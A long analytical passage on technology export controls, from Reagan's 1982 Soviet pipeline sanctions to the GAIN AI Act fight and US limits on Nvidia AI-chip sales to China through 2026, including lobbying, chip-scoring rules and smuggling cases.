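
In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and transporting oil and gas. The Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The pipeline's compressors needed turbine rotors that GE had patented. In *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, Hardt and Gold (1982) put the blocked order for rotors and other parts at $175 million. Caterpillar lost an $80 million sale of pipelaying machines less than three weeks after receiving permission for it.

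A Caterpillar spokesperson told the Multinational Monitor (1982), "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu." Komatsu, Caterpillar's Japanese rival, signed contracts for 900 pipelayers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed stopping the pipeline, while the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, wanted an embargo on all trade with the Soviet Union.

European companies could also get around the ban, since the French company Alsthom-Atlantique made the same rotors under license from GE. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licenses. European governments were angrier about this than about the original ban, because it applied American law to contracts that their companies had already signed. The German manufacturer AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract, and its parent was close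 to bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

The dispute left Dresser Industries, a Texas company, facing conflicting American and French demands. It told its French subsidiary to stop work on 21 compressors, but the French government ordered the subsidiary to finish them. When three left Le Havre by ship in August, Washington cut the subsidiary off from all American goods. Britain also ordered companies to honor their contracts, and Italian and German manufacturers shipped equipment too. The United States imposed penalties after each shipment, but by September the administration had narrowed them to oil and gas equipment. That month the House of Representatives passed a bill to end the sanctions, with an amendment requiring the president to first certify that the Soviet Union was not using forced labor.

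On November 9 Reagan's advisers debated what to do. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1982), Secretary of State George Shultz said that the Soviet Union would eventually complete the pipeline, and that American sanctions still in force then would look like a failure. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some pressure on the allies. He doubted that Alsthom could soon replace GE, since most observers thought it would need at least two years. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige answered that Alsthom would move in as soon as it saw GE shut out of the world market. He said some of the options would penalize American companies while European ones took their business.

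Reagan lifted the sanctions four days later. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. French officials denied there was any such agreement, according to a New Zealand newspaper on Papers Past. A reporter told Reagan that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing."

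Allied resistance seems to have mattered more than the exporters' complaints in ending the sanctions. American companies had objected since the winter, yet Reagan expanded the sanctions in June. But once officials accepted that the sanctions should change, the exporters' losses helped decide how much. Several advisers wanted to keep controls on refining and pipeline equipment, with exceptions for some sales. Reagan canceled the sanctions entirely, as Baldrige favored. Older American controls on equipment for finding and producing oil stayed in force.

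The failure of the 1982 pipeline sanctions was predictable from an American attempt in 1962 to keep large steel pipe from a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany stopped three of its companies from filling a $28 million order, but Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden went on selling, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Congressional Research Service. Soviet factories learned to make the pipe, and the line opened slightly late. In 1982 Soviet factories again began making a substitute, this time for a turbine. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) judged that the sanctions had made finishing the pipeline a matter of national prestige. In 2026 European officials objected to another American measure, the Match Act, a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment built abroad. The EU's trade commissioner said controls among allies must be agreed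 and not imposed, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

### Comparing the cases

The entries for market size are rough, because no source measures all five markets in the same way.

| | Civilian market | Suppliers | Agreement among their governments | Lesser version on sale | Buyers at home affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 48 sold in 2025, at €160 million or more each | One | Yes, after American pressure | Yes, DUV machines | No |
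| Night vision | Large for thermal cameras, smaller for intensifiers | Several, including Chinese and Russian companies | Yes among Western allies | Yes, slower cameras and weaker tubes | No |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Several billion dollars a year for enrichment | Four large enrichers | Mostly, since 1978 | Yes, fuel instead of plants | No |
| Jet-engine hot section | Tens of billions of dollars a year for engines | A handful | Mostly | Yes, complete engines | No |
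| Pipeline equipment, 1982 | $10 billion to $15 billion over five years | Several | No | No | No |

The size of the civilian market does not explain why four of these restrictions survived and one failed, since airlines spend far more on engines than the Soviet Union planned to spend on pipeline equipment. The factor in the last column doesn't explain it either, but it may explain part of the difference between the four survivors and the restrictions on encryption and GPS, which inconvenienced millions of Americans and so gave the exporters allies.

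All four restrictions that survived left companies something to sell, while the pipeline sanctions did not. The encryption rules also allowed a lesser version, with a 40-bit key, but customers rejected it. A DUV machine is still very useful to a chipmaker, and a sealed engine flies as well as any other. A lesser version seems to relieve commercial pressure only if most customers can do what they want with it.

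Agreement among the suppliers' governments is the explanation that fits the five cases best. A comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that it matters more than the number of suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The nuclear controls have lasted anyway, because the manufacturers' governments mostly cooperate. A single supplier does make agreement much easier, as when the Americans had to persuade only the Dutch.

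Governments also wanted to keep enrichment plants and the best night vision from potential enemies indefinitely, while Reagan imposed the pipeline sanctions to punish the Soviet Union for events in Poland and had named conditions for lifting them. At the November meeting General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the choice basically not a military matter. Defense officials fight harder for a restriction that protects a weapon than for one that makes a diplomatic point, so the pipeline sanctions might not have lasted long even with allied support.

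Five cases cannot settle which of these explanations is right. They can refute the strongest form of the claim about civilian sales, that no restriction on a commercially valuable technology lasts, because one counterexample is enough. But they cannot show how often restrictions last, because four of the five were chosen for having lasted. Suppose that supplier governments had agreed on 50 restrictions and 46 had collapsed. Someone who looked only at the four survivors would find agreement every time and conclude that agreement made them last. The computer limits may illustrate this problem, since they rose steeply despite the agreement between Japan and the United States. A better test would take a complete control list from one year, such as CoCom's in 1990, and follow every entry on it.

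Whether a restriction counts as having survived also depends on the date of the assessment. The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines had lasted seven years by 2026. The degraded GPS signal lasted ten years and the munitions rules for communications satellites lasted fifteen, so a study done seven years into either would have counted it as a survivor.

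## Splits within industry over technology restrictions

Most companies in the earlier cases wanted looser rules because they wanted to sell. But a restriction that hurts one company often helps another. Some firms sell the equipment that exporters need to comply. Domestic buyers may find it easier to get a product that foreigners can no longer order. An exporter that already must follow a rule may want its government to impose the same rule on foreign rivals.

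The invented example of a ban that costs one company $5 billion a year shows how much such allies could matter. It was worthwhile for the company to buy five percentage points of probability, but not for any citizen to buy even one. Suppose the ban also benefits two domestic buyers by $2 billion a year each. A point is worth $20 million to each of them, so one will pay for the first two points, at $10 million and $20 million, and the other will benefit for free. If they cooperate, a point is worth $40 million to them together, and they will buy four, nearly as many as the company that wants the ban gone.

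### Key recovery and Chinese rockets

The encryption policy of October 1996 made key recovery a condition for most exports of encryption with long keys, which created customers for the few firms that sold key recovery. Mass-market companies such as Microsoft and Netscape would have had to build it into products whose foreign buyers did not want it.

The vendors' advantage depended on the government and ended in less than two years, when the administration dropped its demand for key-recovery plans. Business support didn't save the policy, probably because hardly anyone else wanted what the vendors were selling.

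American rocket companies had a similar reason to favor restrictions on satellite makers, since they lost a launch whenever a satellite went up on a Chinese rocket. But rivalry between companies does little to explain the satellite makers' defeat in 1998, which Lamb traces to disagreement over how closely to deal with China and to fights between the State and Commerce departments and between Republicans and Clinton.

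Some companies also had interests on both sides. Boeing, which built rockets, bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. It was also a partner in Sea Launch, a launch venture with Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies. Cheap Chinese rockets would take some launches from such a company but help it sell satellites.

### American buyers first

In 2025 a much sharper split opened over AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the dominant seller, wanted to sell them in China, while American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, were competing for them at home. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act to make chipmakers serve American customers first.

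Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Roger Wicker put the measure into his amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House had already passed its version without the measure, so negotiators from the two chambers would decide whether to keep it.

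Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a separate bill in November, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Under this bill, if Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 data-center chips to a Chinese company, it would have to announce the offer publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. If an American company asked for 4,000 and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, Nvidia would have to give it preference.

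Nvidia could then apply for a license to sell the other 6,000, but it would also have to certify that no American with a documented order was waiting longer than normal for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relied on much the same production process or supplies. It would have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog within 12 months, and that it was not offering foreigners a better price or terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to refuse any application without the certificate, but the bill did not oblige it to approve an application that had one.

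The backlog condition was the strictest. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as a right of first refusal, not an export ban, but the bill would have worked much like a ban while American customers were waiting for late orders. A company's statements to investors counted as evidence of what it could foresee. On an earnings call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said, "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Nvidia later explained that chip sales and rented cloud capacity were different.

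### The dispute over the shortage

Nvidia and outside observers disagreed about whether sales to China took chips away from Americans. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said that every chip made for Nvidia since 2022 had many other willing buyers, so each one sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer. Nvidia replied that the H20, the weaker chip it sold to China, had no effect on its other products. Brian McGrail, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was not convinced, because the H20 has the same components as Nvidia's other chips and comes from the same factories.

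The analyst Paul Triolo suggested that waits of several months might be normal for advanced chips. Settling the question required production figures that Nvidia and its suppliers had but most people in the debate did not. The November bill in effect adopted McGrail's view, since it let a backlog for one chip block exports of another.

Allen's own institute, CSIS, also published a critique of the measure. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the measure would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits and that posed no threat to national security.

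### A broad text and a narrower one

The text that senators considered in September was broader than the November bill. It required a license to send an advanced chip anywhere outside three listed groups of countries (Congressional Record, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked congressional leaders to drop the measure. Its president, Neuffer (2025), complained that supporters had added the measure without a committee review. He said it would extend controls to more than 140 additional countries, and that customers would turn to foreign suppliers if American ones seemed unreliable.

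| | September text | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Any country outside three listed groups | Companies in or controlled from countries under an American arms embargo, including China |
| Chips covered | Even those in game consoles, according to Neuffer | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| What could hold up a sale | Any American's mere signal of interest, according to Neuffer | A purchase request that the American buyer follows up, or an existing backlog |
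| Confidential business information | Sellers would have to publish it, according to Neuffer | Sellers need not reveal customers, prices or contract terms |

The narrower November bill met several of the association's objections, but the association and Nvidia still opposed the measure in December. They probably objected mainly to the limit on sales to China, which the bill kept.

### What the supporters stood to gain

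Microsoft publicly supported the measure to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was also in favor. Meta and Google took no position. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarized but could not confirm. BusinessWorld reprinted the Reuters summary as *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*.

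Microsoft and Amazon would have been ahead of Chinese companies in the queue for chips. They also stood to gain from another part of the bill, which would have let a company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" send advanced chips to data centers in most other countries without a license, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that the bill's supporters favored such an exemption.

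A trusted company would have to protect its chips from theft and diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and be no more than 10 percent owned by entities based in countries such as China. It would also have to submit to yearly audits or attest that it was complying.

The bill's rule on American priority also exempted chips that a company designed and made exclusively for its own use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make their own AI chips, though it is debatable whether a chip that a cloud company rents to customers is for its own use. The exemption would not have covered the chips that Nvidia makes to sell.

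Commercial interest does not predict every company's position. Google, like Amazon, buys chips and makes its own, but it stayed neutral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had openly supported export controls, but Anthropic would also benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so its support could reflect conviction or commercial interest.

Fear of Nvidia may also have kept some companies quiet. In October none of the leading AI developers had made a formal public statement on the measure. Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a company that spoke out risked going to "the back of the line" for chips. Some people thought that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also used chips from Amazon and Google. If they were right, more of Nvidia's customers wanted the bill than publicly supported it.

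Supporters outside industry gave other reasons. In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called the measure pragmatic and "pro-innovation." Elizabeth Warren, in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, said it would keep small businesses and startups from waiting behind China's technology giants. Startups seldom buy chips on the scale of Microsoft or Amazon, so the largest direct gains would probably have gone to big cloud companies.

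### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia spent $620,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, when the measure entered the Senate's defense bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). It reported $4.95 million for the full year, nearly eight times its 2024 total, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

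Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025 was about that much, and it also covered subjects such as energy, quantum computing and workforce training. Lobbying reports don't divide spending by subject. Nvidia (2026), for example, reported one total of $1.29 million for five policy areas in the first quarter of 2026. Four of the five lobbyists named in that report had worked in Congress or the executive branch.

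Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which supported the measure, together spent $7.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, whose exports the measure would also have limited, spent $3.4 million. Amazon and Microsoft also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and much else, so they may well have spent less than Nvidia on this measure. Still, Nvidia didn't win simply by having the larger lobbying budget.

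Nvidia also had White House support. By September, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure. He thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was more important than limiting sales. On November 20, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure.

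Huang came to Washington on December 3 and met Trump and Republican senators. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Nvidia prove that American companies came first. Negotiators had already left the act out of the defense bill. Huang called their decision wise and said the act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than a Biden-era export rule that Trump had scrapped, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

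Warren later credited Huang's lobbying for the outcome (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The White House's opposition might have been enough without it, especially as the House had never adopted the measure. But Nvidia had also influenced the White House. Huang had lobbied Trump at Trump's Florida home about exports of the H20, which Trump allowed after first planning to block them.

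Congress was still willing to restrict other business with China. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that, in the week negotiators finished the defense bill, sources expected it to limit American investment in Chinese AI and other military technologies.

### Makers of chipmaking machines

Unlike Nvidia, American companies that make chipmaking machines have several of their strongest competitors in allied countries. Suppose Chinese factories spend $10 billion a year on one type of machine, half of it with an American company and half with a Japanese one. If only the United States bans sales, the American company loses $5 billion and the Japanese company may gain that much. If Japan imposes the same ban, the American company still sells nothing in China, but its competitor no longer has the extra money to develop better machines.

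The American company would therefore do best with no ban, but it would prefer a ban that also covers Japan to one that covers only American companies. This gives it a reason to ask its government for wider controls, especially if it expects the American ban to last. Caterpillar was in a similar position in 1982, when it could not sell pipelayers to the Soviet Union but Komatsu still could.

The Match Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies and then direct the administration to apply the controls to foreign companies, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron would lose sales. Lawmakers softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so foreign companies would instead need American permission to service them.

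Nvidia would gain little from an agreement with allies, because an important competitor, Huawei, is Chinese. It might gain from limits on chipmaking machines, which make it harder for Chinese factories to produce Huawei's chips. Limits on Nvidia's chips could in turn help the machine makers, because Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy Chinese chips, and the factories that make those chips need machines. A government that restricts both chips and machines removes most of these benefits.

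### Open-weight and closed AI models

AI developers' interests conflict in a similar way. Some developers publish their models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Others charge for access to closed models. A license requirement for publishing powerful models would deprive open-weight developers of their product. It would burden closed developers much less and would remove a free competitor.

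A rule about which foreigners may use a model would burden closed developers more than open ones. A closed developer would have to check its customers and turn some away, while people abroad could keep running an open model they had already downloaded. In the 1990s, people abroad could likewise use PGP, a free encryption program, while American software companies still needed licenses to export strong encryption.

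Closed developers thus have a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of open weights, and open developers have one to play them down. Each side still has a valid argument, because a developer can't recall a published model, and a ban on publishing in one country achieves little if developers elsewhere publish equally good models.

Both sides of the debate have money for lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million on subjects that included open-source AI and the defense bill, according to Axios. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, spent $1 million on subjects that included export controls. Lobbying reports list subjects but not positions, so they don't establish whether the two companies lobbied against each other. At the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, dismissed the question, saying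 that the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems."

### Advantage and security

A split in industry helps politicians who want a restriction, because they can point to companies that support it. Banks and Warren could present the GAIN AI Act as help for American business. Its supporters also described it as putting America first, hoping this would appeal to the Trump administration.

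But priority would have helped Microsoft and Amazon only during a shortage. Once Nvidia could fill every American order on time, it could truthfully certify that it had no backlog, and the act would no longer restrict its sales to China. A senator who wants to keep computing power from the Chinese military would worry more at that point, because Nvidia would have more chips to sell to China.

The exemption would have given trusted companies a more durable reason to defend the act, since they would have lost it if Congress repealed the act. But the exemption also carried a security risk. Scott said there were reports of Chinese developers renting advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The bill required trusted companies to guard against diversion of the chips themselves, but its listed conditions did not cover who could rent them remotely. BIS could have added such a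 condition when it wrote the regulations, but the companies would have had a reason to resist it.

A company can also change sides once it sells a way to comply. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking chips' locations was untested and perhaps impossible. In late 2026, when a tracking requirement was close to passing, Nvidia announced that some cloud customers abroad would have to use its own tracking software, according to Eastland. If the requirement becomes law, Nvidia will have a working product that its competitors may lack.

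By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was outspending Nvidia on lobbying, $1.97 million to $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* attributed Congress's move toward new chip restrictions that autumn in large part to a scandal over Nvidia chips diverted to China. Banks's new bill aims to block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Unlike a right of first refusal, such a ban would apply whether or not there was a shortage at home.

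## AI chips and China: loosening under commercial pressure, then a turn back to restriction

American limits on selling AI chips to China began in 2022, three years before the fight over the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia first redesigned its chips to stay within them. The Trump administration then let the company sell more, and in December 2025 it approved sales of a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the one China had been buying. A year later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China, Congress was preparing to set stricter limits by law.

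### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the most multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do, in trillions per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two calculations. Training or running an AI model takes enormous numbers of them. Nvidia's H100, its best chip of 2022, can do 494.75 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832.

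Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition targeted training, in which thousands of chips constantly share partial results. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with the link slowed to 400. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with a slower link.

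Engineers could write software to work around slow connections between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and the model was competitive with leading American ones.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a license. To stop companies from cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones, BIS also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A quarter of an H100 would score 3,958, but its density would be 19, far above the 5.92 threshold for the strictest controls. Looser licensing terms applied to a middle band that began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

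Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, just below both figures.

| Chip | TPP | Link (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | License needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
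| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licenses from January 2026 |
| Blackwell Ultra | about 56,000 | 1,800 | No licenses |

Like the computer score of the 1990s, TPP leaves out how fast a chip can read data from memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. A chip running a chatbot for one user has to read the whole model from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second, while the H100, at 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 48. So although the H20 was a poor chip for training models, it was a good one for running them.

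As chips improved, computers exceeded the export limits of the 1990s. With AI chips, Nvidia also designed less powerful versions to meet each limit, which took it only months. It could do this because a numerical limit defines exactly what a manufacturer may sell.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the license requirement for advanced chips to most of the world. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* exempted eighteen close allies and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, about 50,000 H100s. A buyer there could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Nvidia and the big cloud companies objected. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day on a tour of Gulf states that wanted to buy American chips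 in bulk.

The Trump administration had just tightened the limits on China. On April 9 BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which privately tells a company that certain exports now need a license. It covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. Sales to China, including Hong Kong, had made up $17.1 billion, or 13 percent, of its revenue in the previous financial year.

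In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licenses for the H20, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export law of 2018 bars fees for license applications.

The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about whether the H20 allowed hidden access, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

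### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official in January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualified.

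Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change cut the performance gap between the controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios match the scores of the Blackwell Ultra, the H20 and the H200.

Under the text in the Federal Register, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many of each product as it shipped to American customers, and it had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Weeks earlier, White House officials had asked Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act, which had a similar purpose, but BIS could relax its own conditions without asking Congress.

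The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where they faced a 25 percent import tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials may have chosen an import tariff because the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

### How many chips China received

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but neither Nvidia nor AMD had shipped any of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. It also cites a New York Times finding that some of the roughly two dozen approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

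Later in the year, in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

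Nvidia hasn't said how many chips the $2.4 billion covers. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, more than seven times the quarter's sales. Either Nvidia booked many of them in another quarter, it had not yet booked them, or the estimate is too high. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese officials, not American ones, were holding up those chips.

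On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not give a reason.

### Nvidia's argument about Huawei

Huang's main argument for selling to China is that a ban gives Huawei, Nvidia's leading Chinese competitor, a home market without its strongest rival. Huawei could use the revenue to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers would write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

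The encryption limits did help foreign companies in this way, since Brokat built its business on customers whom American companies could not serve. In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent, from 95 percent four years earlier, before the controls began.

But Beijing was also protecting Huawei's market. American officials offered China the H200, a far better chip than the H20. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Beijing would reserve the market for Chinese companies anyway, lifting the American ban does little to keep Huawei from taking it. Nvidia could plausibly answer that the sudden ban of April 2025 taught Beijing not to depend on American chips, although China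 had already been trying to build its own chip industry for many years.

Huawei also can't yet make enough chips to supply the market it would be left with. Its Ascend 910C comes close to the H200 in quality, with a score of about 12,500, four-fifths of the H200's. But in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. By the following May, BIS had approved more than four times that number of American chips. Chinese factories struggle to make more without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and extra revenue does not quickly fix that.

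The Business Times notes that the hawks cite testimony that controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips, but it still considers the point about Huawei the strongest argument against the controls. That argument is much stronger over ten years than over two, because a ban probably speeds up the development of a capable Chinese industry but leaves Chinese AI developers short of computing power until then. The balance between those effects depends largely on how much the next few years of AI development matter, which the two sides disagree about.

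### Lobbying, bargaining or conviction

Huang's access to Trump is well documented. He told senators he had attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and donated $25 million toward a White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the ballroom gift came months before the H200 approval. Huang also met Trump on July 10, 2025, four days before Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licenses.

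But the lobbying did not always work. BIS barred the H20 within days of the Mar-a-Lago dinner. Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips and never got it, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had the same access then and far more money at stake. Officials seem to have let him sell chips they already regarded as second-rate, but not the best ones.

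Trade bargaining explains the H20's return fairly well. China had cut its exports of rare-earth magnets that spring, and the two countries were negotiating a truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the H20 controls had been a negotiating chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to the agreement on magnets. Both officials had reason to present a concession to Nvidia as part of a deal with China, but the timing supports their account.

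It explains the H200 less well. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licenses as part of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But if Beijing had bargained hard for the chips, it would probably have let them in. Chinese officials may have wanted the option to buy them, or a better chip, but their behavior suggests that Nvidia wanted the sale more than Beijing did.

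Some officials also believed in the policy. Kessler said the H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had long argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Belief alone doesn't explain the timing, since Sacks already held this view in April 2025, when BIS barred the H20. Officials who believed in selling gave Trump a security reason to do what Huang asked, as William Perry's Pentagon had done for computer companies in the 1990s. Lobbying seems the best explanation for the H200, and trade bargaining for the H20, but nobody outside the White House can separate the two influences with confidence.

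### Megaspeed and smuggled servers

Chips can be smuggled after Nvidia has sold them. The company sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to cloud companies and data centers, which may resell or move them. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the leaks occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." The number of chips smuggled this way is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

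The inquiry centers on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center operator and major Nvidia customer. American authorities suspect it of helping China obtain restricted chips, and a former executive, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her but has admitted an affair with her, says he doesn't believe she is one.

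Huang testified that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of its shipments. Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

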